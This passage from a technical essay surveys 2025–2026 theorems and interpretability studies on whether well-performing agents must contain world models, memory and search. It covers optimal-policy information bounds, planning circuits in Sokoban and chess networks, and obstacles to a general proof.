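Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive and attributes it to the goals referring to the true states, which means the machine can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred to observations instead, a machine whose observations were all alike could be optimal without any information about p. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false, because wandering at random would no longer be the best way to carry out the tries. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an investigator could recover from an agent that is good only at goals about its observations.

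The blind machine also shows that the theorem implies little about learning. The machine has no experience from which to estimate p, so if it bets well, someone must have worked out the right first moves and built them in. The policy then contains a world model by the 2025 definition, but the machine has no process that forms or updates one.

### Simpler goals

The 2025 bets are short in English but enormous in the formal language of goals, which has to list every acceptable pattern of successes and failures. A bet on 50 tries has 2⁵⁰ alternatives, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. For deterministic agents, Cifuentes uses only goals with two alternatives, and the number of such goals grows exponentially with depth rather than doubly exponentially.

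The agent now chooses between r successes in a row and s failures in a row. A perfect agent picks the successes when pʳ is greater than (1 − p)ˢ. For p = 0.3, these are the choices against ten failures in a row, which have a probability of 0.028:

| Successes in a row | Probability | Perfect agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | successes |
| 2 | 0.09 | successes |
| 3 | 0.027 | failures |

The change between two and three successes means p lies between about 0.245 and 0.302. Against 100 failures, the change comes between 29 and 30 successes, so p must lie between about 0.297 and 0.302. The error shrinks roughly as (log N)/N, faster than before, and the same rate holds for imperfect agents with a failure rate below one half.

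The theorem now assumes less, but its premise is still strange. The agent must do nearly as well as the best policy at goals like this, even though a run of 100 failures has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ here. Nobody could check that by watching how often the agent succeeds.

### How many bits a policy reveals

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), Harwood, Faustino and Altair consider agents with a single built-in goal, which these recovery theorems don't cover. They find the 2025 goals unnatural and instead use a standard one, the total reward an agent collects over time from the states it visits. They calculate how much someone learns about an unknown environment from being told which policy is best in it.

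The environment is an MDP with n states and m actions. The investigator starts with no idea of the transition probabilities and treats all possible environments as equally likely. The agent sees the full state, has no memory and never acts at random, so its policy is a list of one action for each state, and there are mⁿ such lists. Harwood and colleagues prove that the best policy provides exactly

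n log₂ m

bits of information about the environment. The answer is the same for every reward function that doesn't give all states the same reward. It also doesn't matter whether the agent adds up rewards over a limited time, discounts later ones or maximises the long-run average (apart from a minor condition when only a single step counts).

A lamp with two states and two buttons is the smallest interesting case. The agent gets a point whenever the lamp is on. Suppose these are the chances that the lamp will be on after each press:

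| Lamp now | Button 1 | Button 2 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.9 | 0.4 | Button 1 |
| On | 0.2 | 0.6 | Button 2 |

Someone who sees only the last column learns that the first button is better when the lamp is off and the second is better when it is on. Each fact had an even chance of being true, so together they provide two bits of information, which matches 2 × log₂ 2. This policy, like a myopic agent's, doesn't reveal the probabilities themselves.

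With more states, the best action also depends on where each next state leads, so the information no longer breaks up into comparisons of two probabilities. The proof uses a symmetry instead. For any two policies, we can swap the effects of their actions in the environment wherever they choose differently. The second policy then has the same effects in the altered environment as the first had in the original. So if the first was best before the swap, the second is best after it, and each policy must be best in an equal share of all environments. Harwood and colleagues also show that ties for best are so rare that they don't affect the total. Learning the best policy therefore narrows the possible environments to one part in mⁿ.

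For the 2025 experiment's environment, with 20 states and 5 actions, the formula gives about 46 bits. This is very little information about the 2,000 transition probabilities, but it is exactly the amount needed to write down the policy, which lists one of five actions for each of the 20 states. Since the environment almost always determines the best policy, the policy can't provide more information than this, and the theorem establishes that it provides the full amount.

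The figure depends heavily on what the investigator already knows. A thermostat that distinguishes ten temperatures and can turn a heater on or off would, if it were optimal, provide ten bits to an investigator who thinks a heater is as likely to cool a room as to warm it. Harwood and colleagues extend the result to any starting beliefs that treat the actions alike. Someone who knows what heaters do doesn't treat on and off alike, and would learn much less.

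Harwood and colleagues say they make no claim about the form or implementation of a world model. The list of actions is a lookup table that contains all the bits in the theorem without any further mechanism. The result is useful for the conjecture mainly because it measures how little a single goal requires. It covers only perfectly optimal policies, and extending it to nearly optimal policies, hidden states or agents with memory is still an open problem.

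### What forgetting costs

The theorems that Nayebi published in March 2026 are about memory. In them, an agent in a POMDP bets on its future observations. An investigator names a sequence of actions and something that might be observed during it. The agent bets on whether it will be observed, and then the actions take place. The agent can act at random, and Nayebi again measures average regret over many such bets.

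These bets avoid the main oddity in Cifuentes's treatment of hidden states because they are about what the agent will observe, and a blind machine has no such bets to get right.

Suppose the cleaning machine can sense dirt but not which square it is on. The right-hand square is by the door, so when clean it has a 90% chance of being dirty one step later. For the left-hand square, the chance is 10%. The machine has just moved, and its sensor now reads "clean". The chance that the sensor will read "dirty" if the machine does nothing for one step depends on whether its last move was to the right or to the left, which the current reading doesn't show.

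A machine with no memory of its last move must bet the same way in both cases. If it bets on the wrong side, it wins with probability 0.1 instead of a possible 0.9, so its regret is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89.

| How the machine bets | Regret after moving right | Regret after moving left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on dirt | 0 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Always against dirt | 0.89 | 0 | 0.44 |
| By coin toss | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
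| According to its last move | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No way of mixing the bets brings the average below 0.44, because whatever the machine gains in one case it loses in the other. Nayebi's memory theorem generalises this. Suppose an observation has a probability of at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after another. A memory that merges the two histories causes an average regret on that bet of at least

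2γ / (1 + 2γ)

which is 0.44 for γ = 0.4. Over a whole range of bets and pairs of histories, the average regret is at least this figure multiplied by the share of cases in which such a merger matters. If a machine's average regret is only 0.02, then mergers as bad as the one in the table can affect at most 4.5% of the cases.

Older results on POMDPs show that it is enough for an agent to track the probability of each hidden state. Nayebi shows that some of this information is also necessary, even for agents that are far from optimal. This holds only if the bets include cases where each side is clearly better. For example, in a house where nothing ever gets dirty, a machine can always bet against dirt without remembering anything.

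The theorem constrains an agent's internals by limiting which pasts can lead to the same memory, but it sets only a minimum on what the agent must remember. A machine that records its whole history on tape satisfies it without computing any predictions, because it never gives two different pasts the same memory. The usual counterexample to the conjecture, a lookup table with a row for every sequence of observations and actions, satisfies it for the same reason.

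### Recovering the predictions

An agent can always pick the better side of a bet without revealing how likely it is to win. Suppose a curtain hides a lamp that is permanently on or permanently off, and the agent bets on what it will see when the curtain opens. The best bet is "on" whether the probability of "on" is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi uses an environment like this to prove that even a perfect agent's bets needn't determine its predictions.

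The 2025 proof avoided this problem by using how often a transition would succeed in many independent tries. Repetition doesn't help with the lamp because every later look gives the same result as the first.

Nayebi's solution is to vary the alternative. The agent chooses between betting on the observation and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Take ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and an observation with a probability of 0.72. A perfect agent prefers to bet on the observation against the seven lotteries up to 0.65, and prefers the lottery in the other three cases. The investigator's estimate is 7/10. For K lotteries and an average regret of δ, the average squared error of such estimates is at most

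2δ + 1/(4K²)

With ten lotteries, this allows a typical error of up to 0.05 for a perfect agent and up to 0.15 for one with an average regret of 0.01. Adding lotteries reduces the first error but hardly changes the second, which comes almost entirely from the agent's mistakes.

Under stronger conditions, an investigator can also recover the rules by which the predictions change. A finite set of core predictions must determine all the others. The chance of making a given observation and then having a core prediction come true must also be a fixed weighted sum of the present core predictions. Finally, the investigator must question the agent after several sufficiently different histories, which in practice requires being able to reset the environment. The investigator can then run the recovered model forward step by step, much as a planner would. Nayebi expects these conditions to hold only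 in restricted settings.

Even a perfect model of this kind leaves out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose each of two buttons lights a lamp half the time. A hidden coin may decide whether the lamp lights, whichever button the agent presses, or it may decide which button works. Both versions give the same transition probabilities. But if the agent presses one button and the lamp lights, the other button would also have lit it in the first version but not in the second. Nayebi proves that the recovery method for visible states can't distinguish such cases. A planner that only compares future actions doesn't need to distinguish them.

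### Distinctions without separate parts

One of Nayebi's corollaries, "informational modularity", has a name that sounds very close to the conjecture. Suppose the bets fall into separate groups, such as half about dirt and half about the machine's battery. If regret over all the bets is low, the memory can't often merge histories whose differences matter for either group. With an average regret of 0.01, serious mergers can affect at most 4.5% of cases within each group.

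The limit is weaker for rarer groups. If only one bet in a hundred is about the battery, the corollary allows serious mergers in all the battery cases, because losing those bets hardly changes the overall average.

More importantly, the corollary specifies which distinctions the memory must keep but not where it keeps them. Suppose the machine must track which of two squares it is on and whether its battery is low. It could use one bit for each, or it could store a single number from 1 to 4, with the four combinations numbered in an arbitrary order. Both memories keep the necessary distinctions and lead to the same bets, but only the first has separate parts for location and battery. Even that isn't the kind of separation the conjecture requires. Wentworth's Markov-blanket test concerns whether a search process exchanges information with everything else only through a narrow interface, and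 the corollary doesn't involve a search process.

Another corollary applies when a condition lasts for some time and reverses the right bets. If a dog visits on some days and makes the left-hand square the dirty one, a machine with low regret must keep track of whether the dog is there. Nayebi compares such lasting internal variables to emotions, which affect many decisions at once, but does not claim that the machine feels anything. The variable in this example tracks a fact about the dog. It does not represent what the machine wants, which would be the third part of an agent, because what counts as winning is set from outside with each bet.

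Like Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem, the last corollary requires that memory hold no more than the tasks need. If two agents have vanishing regret on the same bets and neither's memory makes unnecessary distinctions, their memories are relabellings of each other. This requirement excludes the tape of the whole history but still permits the single number from 1 to 4, which is a relabelling of the two separate bits.

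A minimal memory may also contain much less than a model of the environment. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, give an example with a hidden bit. One action resets the bit at random and another leaves it alone, and after each action the agent gets a noisy reading. If readings are right nine times in ten, one reading gives 90% confidence in the bit's value, two that agree give 98.8%, and three give 99.86%. A model that covers every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states, because the agent could keep leaving the bit alone and become more and more confident. But a controller with three memory states that resets the bit after leaving it alone once or twice encounters only finitely many levels of confidence, so a finite model can predict everything it will ever do and see. A compact model found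 in an agent may therefore describe only the agent's routine, and could be useless for predicting what would happen if the agent did something new.

### From memory to planning

Nayebi's agent chooses only a bet, because the investigator has already fixed the actions, so this setting can't show that an agent needs to plan. Cifuentes and Harwood and colleagues don't derive a search process either, and no later theorem from 2026 appears to.

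Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, come closest to addressing planning. Their agent faces several versions of an environment without being told which one it is in. They first prove a counterpart of the memory theorem for ordinary actions. If two versions require different actions in the same state, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must usually have different memories when it arrives there. Suppose the agent always reaches that state, a wrong action there loses it one point, later points count as much as earlier ones, and the agent loses at most 0.1 points on average in either version. The distributions of its memories in the two versions must then differ by at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

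For their second theorem, they assume that such a memory contains enough information to estimate how well each action would serve a range of simple "probe" goals, which amount to questions about the next state. They prove that a decoder can then recover approximate transition probabilities from the memory. They also prove that, under a further stability condition, a planner could use these probabilities to estimate the value of actions for other goals.

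Most of the theorem's conclusion follows directly from its assumption, since a memory that can be used to answer every question about the next state must contain predictions of that state. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent itself plans. It shows that a planner with access to this memory would have good information, but that planner could belong to the investigator, and the agent could rely on stored habits.

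Yamin and colleagues tested their ideas in a small grid where a corridor leads to a fork. The goal is at the end of the upper or the lower arm, and the agent knows which. In half of the runs, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and the agent can discover this only by trying them. They trained several kinds of neural network on the task. These are the results for the networks that weren't told about the controls:

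| Network | Success rate | Error in predicting the next state at the fork | Error without using the network's internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Last three steps | 88% | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Running memory of states | 75% | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Running memory of states and actions | 78% | 0.28 | 0.48 |

The network without memory did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, because it was often still at the fork when time ran out. When the networks first reached the fork, a simple classifier couldn't tell from any network's internal state whether the controls were swapped. After they had tried an arm and come back, the classifier was right at least 97% of the time for the networks with memory, but still only 50% for the one without.

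The experiment is good evidence that networks learn to store a hidden fact when they need it. But it doesn't quite match the first theorem, which compares an agent with one that already knows how the controls work. No agent can know this when it first reaches the fork, so every agent will sometimes take a wrong turn. By the theorem's reasoning, then, no agent in this grid can satisfy the theorem's premise.

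### Loops in robust policies

In *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* (2026), Winter Cross, a Dovetail fellow, proves that some policies can't be lookup tables. Cross starts from the mechanism that computes the policy rather than the information in it, and assumes that this mechanism is a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time. The input here is the goal and the history so far, and the internal state the automaton ends in determines the action.

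Altair suggested ruling out lookup tables by enlarging the class of environments until the table had no row for some situation. Cross turns this idea into a theorem. The environment grows without limit, and a policy's performance is the sum of its chances of success over all starting states and goals. The faster this sum grows, the more robust the policy is. A lookup table has finitely many rows and takes one default action in every other situation, so in the long run its performance can grow no faster than that of a policy that always takes the default action.

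Suppose goal number i is to press two buttons alternately for i presses, starting with the left one. A policy that always presses the left button achieves only the first goal. A table with all the rows for the first 50 goals may achieve all 50, but it achieves none after that. An automaton that remembers which button it pressed last, and presses the other, achieves every goal.

Cross proves that any policy more robust than every constant policy must have at least two "classifying" cycles in its automaton:

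1. The policy isn't a lookup table, so there are at least two actions that it takes for infinitely many different inputs.
2. The automaton has only finitely many internal states, so it can deal with infinitely many inputs only by returning to states it has already been in.
3. This gives a cycle for each of the two actions. The cycles lead to different actions, so Cross counts them as distinct, although they can run through the same loop of states.

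This is a step from behaviour to mechanism, because the conclusion is about how the automaton works and a lookup table doesn't satisfy it. Cross notes that a similar result holds for a more powerful automaton with an unlimited stack of memory. But the proof assumes that the policy runs on such a machine, and the structure it establishes is very small. The automaton for the two buttons has the required cycles, yet it stores only its last press.

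Cross interprets the cycles as a sign that the policy exploits some pattern shared by many situations, but says they fall far short of making it an agent. With stronger assumptions about the environment, Cross thinks it might be possible to prove that robust policies need parts that act like a world model, a search process or a representation of values. The present theorem can't show that policies need any of these, because pressing the other button is enough to satisfy it.

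## What has been found inside trained game-playing networks

Trained neural networks allow a more direct test of the conjecture than these theorems do, because researchers can train a network without building in a planner, confirm that it performs well, and then look inside for one. A network that plans fits the conjecture, and one that performs well across many circumstances without planning counts against it, though a single network can't settle a claim about what is very probable.

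Under Wentworth's standard, a part of the network counts as a search process only if changing its goal alone makes it return a suitable new plan, across a broad range of goals, and it still works when the parts around it are replaced. Finding that a network represents its future moves is not enough, because a system of fixed habits could also have predictable moves.

### A network that pushes boxes

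Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player walks around an 8×8 grid with walls and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong move, such as pushing a box into a corner without a target, can make the level unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play Sokoban. The network has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. It runs through all three layers three times before each move and keeps the numbers from one move to the next. The training was model-free. The network earned points for putting boxes on targets and lost a little for every step, but it had no built-in simulator or search procedure. After 250 million moves of practice, it solved 97.3% of levels it had not trained on.

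### Reading the intended moves

A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's internal numbers. Bush and colleagues guessed that a planner would store, for each square, the direction in which a box will next leave it and the direction from which the player will next step onto it. Either value can be "never". They let the network finish its games, labelled every square with what happened, and trained probes to predict each square's labels from the 32 numbers the network stored for it.

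Each probe has only 160 weights, far too few to solve Sokoban. For comparison, Bush and colleagues trained similar probes on the board itself instead of the network's numbers. These are the F1 scores for the network's second layer, averaged over the five possible answers. A perfect probe scores 1, and both misses and false alarms lower the score.

| What the probe sees | Box directions | Player directions |
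|---|---|---|
| Board, one square | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Board, 3×3 squares | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Network, one square | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Network, 3×3 squares | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Including neighbouring squares in the probe's input improves its predictions a lot when the input is the board, but hardly at all when the input is the network's activations. The network therefore seems to store information about what will happen at each square in the activations for that square.

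A more powerful probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Researchers recovered the whole board from the network's internal numbers, but their probes were nonlinear and might have computed part of the board themselves. A later study removed this doubt by showing that linear probes, which only take weighted sums, also succeed if the squares are coded as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

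Probes can also fail, which makes their successes more informative. Bush and colleagues tested whether the Sokoban network stores its next ten actions in order. Probes for this had 64 times as many weights, but did only modestly better than probes given the board as input. The network's plan is closer to a set of directions marked on the board than to an ordered list of actions.

### Changing the moves

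A probe can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Bush and colleagues therefore edited the network's activations in levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the network then solved the level by the long route.

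| Route edited | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 3, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These were simple levels, 200 of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested their own network of the same design on standard difficult levels. Editing a box's direction changed the network's action as intended in 49% of cases. The edits seemed to fail mainly where the new push would obviously have trapped the box. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked.

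Changing the plan stored in this network changes what the network does, whereas the 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues does not establish whether an agent uses its model.

### Extra time to compute

When Bush and colleagues made their network stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the plan that the probes read became steadily more accurate, and the network solved more of the difficult levels. A fixed reaction to the board would gain nothing from seeing the same board again. The network's ability to benefit from extra time appeared at the same stage of training as the stored plans.

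In the 2024 study, six idle steps increased the success rate by 4.7%. The network also learned to delay on its own. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although each step lowers its score. Its plan improves about 60% faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. Giving it six idle steps at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early circles.

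### From a stored plan to a search

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from a search, which generates several whole or partial plans, evaluates their outcomes and selects the best. In 2024 they found strong evidence of a plan but tentatively concluded that the network does no search. They could not find a stored value for each plan, and the extra time a level needed did not depend on how many positions a standard search algorithm examines on that level.

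*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, revised this account and worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. The three layers have 96 channels in total, each with one number per square, and 59 of them hold routes. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The network's connections extend a route by copying high numbers to the next square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

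Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and the target is on square 7. The route needs a "right" move on each of squares 1 to 6. If each pass adds one square at each end, the network marks squares 1 and 6, then 2 and 5, then 3 and 4, completing the route in three passes. The network ends up choosing shorter routes because they join up sooner. The researchers found no sign that it stores the length of a route.

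Obstacles produce negative numbers. The same connections carry these back along a route and erase it, so that another can replace it. If two routes for a box conflict, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. This mechanism compares alternatives, which the 2024 study had not found, but it compares pieces of routes rather than complete plans.

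The route channels also matter most for performance. Erasing what they had stored from earlier steps reduced the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing only 37 route channels, chosen at random, still reduced it by 41.3%.

I think this network searches, but it only partly meets the conjecture's standard. It accepts different goals because its input includes the target squares. There are 635,376 ways to place four targets on 64 squares, and Bush and colleagues also saw sensible plans in levels with extra boxes and targets. But the aim of putting boxes on targets is fixed in the network's weights, so the input can't specify a different kind of goal, such as keeping a box away from a square.

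The planning part can be separated from the part that acts on the plan. In 2024 the researchers replaced the network's output stage with simple probes, and the rest of the network then solved some levels three to four times as large as any in training. But the planning part has no separate world model that a search could use. The connections that extend a route also encode where a push moves a box, and the numbers that mark the route are also its score. In this respect the network resembles Flint's entangled planner, which does its modelling and planning together.

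Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. That seems fair, but a mesa-optimiser doesn't need to have the three distinguishable parts in the conjecture.

The network's design also helped, because it applies the same weights to every square on every pass, so a rule learned for one square works on all of them. The compression argument predicts that training will favour such general-purpose parts, but here the designers built in much of the reuse.

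### Chess without an explicit search

The strongest chess programs combine a neural network with an explicit search through possible future moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to play without explicit search, and it reached grandmaster strength. However, the network learned by imitating a strong engine, and *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the result as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network. The network's causal history therefore includes a search, as Garrabrant's longer version of the conjecture allows. The network's strength alone doesn't show whether it also searches internally.

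In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested for internal look-ahead in the network that proposes moves for the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. They switched off the engine's external search. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept the roughly 22,500 that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't, because simple rules of thumb were least likely to be enough to solve them.

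They ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied the internal numbers for one square from the altered run into the original run. If this spoiled the answer, the square must have held information the network needed. The square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, was unusually important. Copying its numbers had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct opening move from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the opening move's landing square, the most important other square produced a drop only to about 37%. A probe identified the second move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

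Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found some evidence that the network compares different lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues did not test. In positions with two promising lines, disrupting the squares involved in one often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found signs that the network looks ahead to the player's third move, and weaker signs for the fourth. But the network handles different kinds of position differently, whereas a general-purpose search would presumably use the same machinery for all of them. One component, for example, is very important when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and much less important in most other patterns.

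Even successful look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the same network's chosen move after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer chose the right move but the final output was wrong. The network showed the usual signs of look-ahead on these puzzles. Its later layers tended to replace sacrifices and other forcing moves with quiet ones, even though almost half the puzzles had a forced checkmate. When the researchers steered the network away from its bias toward safe moves, it solved 71.7% of them.

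The look-ahead is therefore one influence on the move, which other influences can override, rather than a separate process whose plan the rest of the network carries out. The network also has no input for a goal. It receives a position and always plays for a good result, so nobody can instruct it to trade queens or reach a draw. It therefore fails the conjecture's test of accepting a broad range of goals, however far ahead it looks.

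### Collections of local rules

Instead of searching, a network could apply many rules that each respond to a particular pattern. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026) broke down a newer Leela network into many simple features and checked some of them against hand-written rules. One feature responds to enemy knights, and another to squares where the enemy queen threatens immediate checkmate. The computations for different candidate moves run largely in parallel.

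In one position, White could checkmate in one move with the queen. The network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and gave a pawn capture 35.8%. A program that reliably searched even one move ahead would have found the checkmate. Lin and colleagues trace the network's mistake to features that gave too much weight to defence.

Othello-GPT provides clearer examples of local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes individual neurons with small decision trees, each with at most four successive tests of the board. Earlier work had found neurons that detect particular patterns that make a move legal, and had intervened on these neurons to confirm that the network uses them. But Othello-GPT is not a counterexample to the conjecture, because it learned to predict legal moves, not to win, and doesn't steer a game towards any outcome.

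Local rules can also combine to perform a search. Each connection in the Sokoban network follows a rule as simple as "if a box goes right from here, continue right from the next square". The network produces and compares routes by applying such rules repeatedly across the board. So researchers who find simple rules inside a network can't tell whether it searches unless they also know how the rules combine.

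Language models can also write out a plan, but that plan is poor evidence of what happens inside them. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examines a language model trained by reinforcement learning on noughts and crosses. In one case, the model's written plan has the opponent reply on an occupied square. In another, the model reports two noughts and one empty square when the board has one nought and six empty squares, but still chooses an optimal move. The paper concludes that the model probably relies on features of the prompt rather than on an internal search grounded in the board.

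### Other designs and other games

Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a more ordinary Sokoban network, which has 24 blocks of layers and no memory. Its plans generally become more accurate through the early blocks, and editing them changes its route. This suggests that planning doesn't depend on repeating the same layers, although this network also preserves the layout of the board.

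The results are less clear for Mini PacMan, a game in which the player eats food in a maze and avoids ghosts. The original probe for the player's movements found little. After some experimentation, Bush and colleagues could predict which squares the player would visit in the next 16 steps. This is weaker evidence than if the original probe had worked, because trying several definitions makes it easier to find one that fits. The researchers leave open whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

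Probes also depend on what researchers think to look for. The 2025 study of the Sokoban network's weights found that the earlier probes had mixed route channels with channels that only correlated with the plan. Editing the player's route channels directly changed the action in 53% of cases, compared with 21% for edits using the probe. 21 of the 96 channels still have no clear interpretation. These methods could easily miss a network that plans in terms nobody thought to test, so failing to find search is much weaker evidence than a successful intervention.

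## Why there is still no general proof

Nobody has settled how separate an agent's parts have to be, so it is unclear whether the Sokoban network supports the conjecture. Altair's struct(π) also still has no formula.

### The missing definition

Brains make it harder to choose a definition of agent-like structure. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that brains evolved to control behaviour, and that the parts that predict are not functionally separate from those that move muscles, store memories and process the senses. If so, a definition that requires narrow interfaces between the parts, as Wentworth's does, might exclude human beings, while a much looser one would include thermostats. Language-model agents do have a clear boundary between the model, which predicts text, and the ordinary software that manages its memory and tools and controls when it stops. But engineers put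 that boundary there, so it isn't evidence that good performance requires one.

One hope is that researchers will find the definition of an agent and the proof together. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair recalls that people found Claude Shannon's definition of information convincing because he derived it from a few intuitive axioms. If meeting a natural standard of performance turned out to require one particular structure, Dovetail would consider that a fairly strong argument for defining agents by that structure.

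Wentworth thinks the problem of natural abstraction comes first, and his yearly plan for AI alignment, most recently updated in *The Plan* (2025), concentrates on it. Natural abstraction is the idea that the world itself makes some summaries of it better than others. His standard example is a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their speeds, so after a short time only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume are useful for prediction, whether the observer is human or superintelligent.

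Wentworth's main tool, natural latents, identifies information of this kind. He considers it much less helpful for deciding how to represent that information, and he describes the question of how a trained network represents its environment as wide open. The world-model theorems of 2025 and 2026 have the same limitation.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem is that no procedure can decide for every program whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

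Altair's lamp with two buttons can illustrate the proof. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program controls the lamp, whichever way the buttons are wired. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P to the end, discards the result, and then follows the switching rule. The new program controls the lamp if P eventually stops, but never presses a button if P runs forever. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

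Rice's theorem seems to threaten the conjecture because Garrabrant wanted a class of programs that could be identified both by what they do and by how they are written. If a procedure could always check how a program is written against the structural description, it would also decide whether the program behaves like an agent, which Rice's theorem forbids. So no feature that a procedure can always detect in code coincides exactly with agent-like behaviour.

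The conjecture claims only that the behaviour implies the structure, so the two don't have to match exactly. For example, suppose each instruction in a programming language can print at most one number each time it runs. Then any program with fewer than a million instructions that prints a million numbers must contain a loop. This is true even though anyone can check a program for loops by reading it, while no procedure can decide for all programs whether they will print a million numbers.

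Garrabrant thought that even the stronger version might have a chance if the claim were probabilistic and considered the program's whole causal history. Rice's theorem is about all possible programs, so it allows a test that is right about nearly all the programs people are likely to meet. Wentworth similarly replies that real agents and environments are not arbitrary programs, and that the theorem applies only if the conjecture is phrased in a particular way. For example, a neural network that does a fixed amount of computation for each answer always stops, so nobody could use one to build the program that the proof of Rice's theorem relies on.

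### Limits on size and time

A more serious obstacle is that many different programs can produce the same behaviour. A stricter performance requirement can't exclude lookup tables, as Cross notes in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, so a proof needs a further constraint, such as a limit on size, running time or memory. The argument about loops, for instance, works only because the program has fewer than a million instructions.

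A limit helps only if someone can prove that programs without the structure exceed it. That is a lower bound, and lower bounds are hard to prove. One working program shows that a task takes at most 10,000 steps, but showing that it takes at least 10,000 means ruling out every faster program, including those nobody has thought of. Excluding Flint's entangled planner would require such a bound.

Sorting has an unusually simple lower bound. Five items can come in 120 orders, and each comparison of two items has two possible results. Six comparisons can therefore distinguish at most 2⁶ = 64 orders, so a program that sorts only by comparing items needs at least seven comparisons in the worst case. The same argument gives 8,530 comparisons for 1,000 items. The argument doesn't apply to programs that can use other information about the items. For example, a program can sort exam marks from 0 to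 100 by counting how often each mark occurs, without comparing any two marks.

Even a good limit on resources may allow more than one structure. A limit of 20,000 comparisons for sorting a shuffled list of 1,000 items excludes insertion sort, which needs about 250,000, but allows both quicksort and merge sort. Quicksort uses a pivot to divide the list and needs about 11,000 comparisons on average. Merge sort has no pivot. It sorts the two halves of the list separately and then combines them, and never needs more than 8,977 comparisons. A limit on resources might similarly allow several designs for a capable system, only some of which have an agent's separate parts.

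Limiting program length creates a separate difficulty, because it can be impossible to prove that a particular behaviour needs a long program. Most behaviours do need one, because there are far more behaviours than short programs. With ten yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules but fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits, so fewer than one rule in eight million has a program that short. To see why proving this for a particular case can be impossible, consider a program that searches all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some string of digits needs a program of at least a million bits, and then prints that string. The searching program is itself far shorter than a million bits, so the proof must have been wrong. A reliable proof system with reasonably short rules therefore contains no such proof for any string. This means a proof of the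 conjecture can't depend on working out the shortest program for each behaviour, unless it also limits running time.

For trained systems, the training process matters as well as the size of the result. A reply to *The Plan* points out that standard training methods improve a network through small local changes. If a mechanism has 1,000 pieces and is useless until all of them are in place, training can find it only by luck. A mechanism that can develop in useful stages of at most 50 pieces is much faster to find. If each extra piece doubles the search time, the first mechanism takes about 10³⁰¹ units of time to find, and each stage of the second takes about 10¹⁵. Training could therefore miss a compact agent and find a larger collection of habits that improves performance at every stage. This is a problem for the compression argument, according to which training should favour whatever takes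 the least space to describe.

### Choosing the environments

A fixed rule can succeed in simple environments, such as mazes without loops. Wentworth warns against the opposite mistake of allowing any environment at all. He expects that someone could "disprove" the conjecture that way, much as one can "prove" that learning is impossible.

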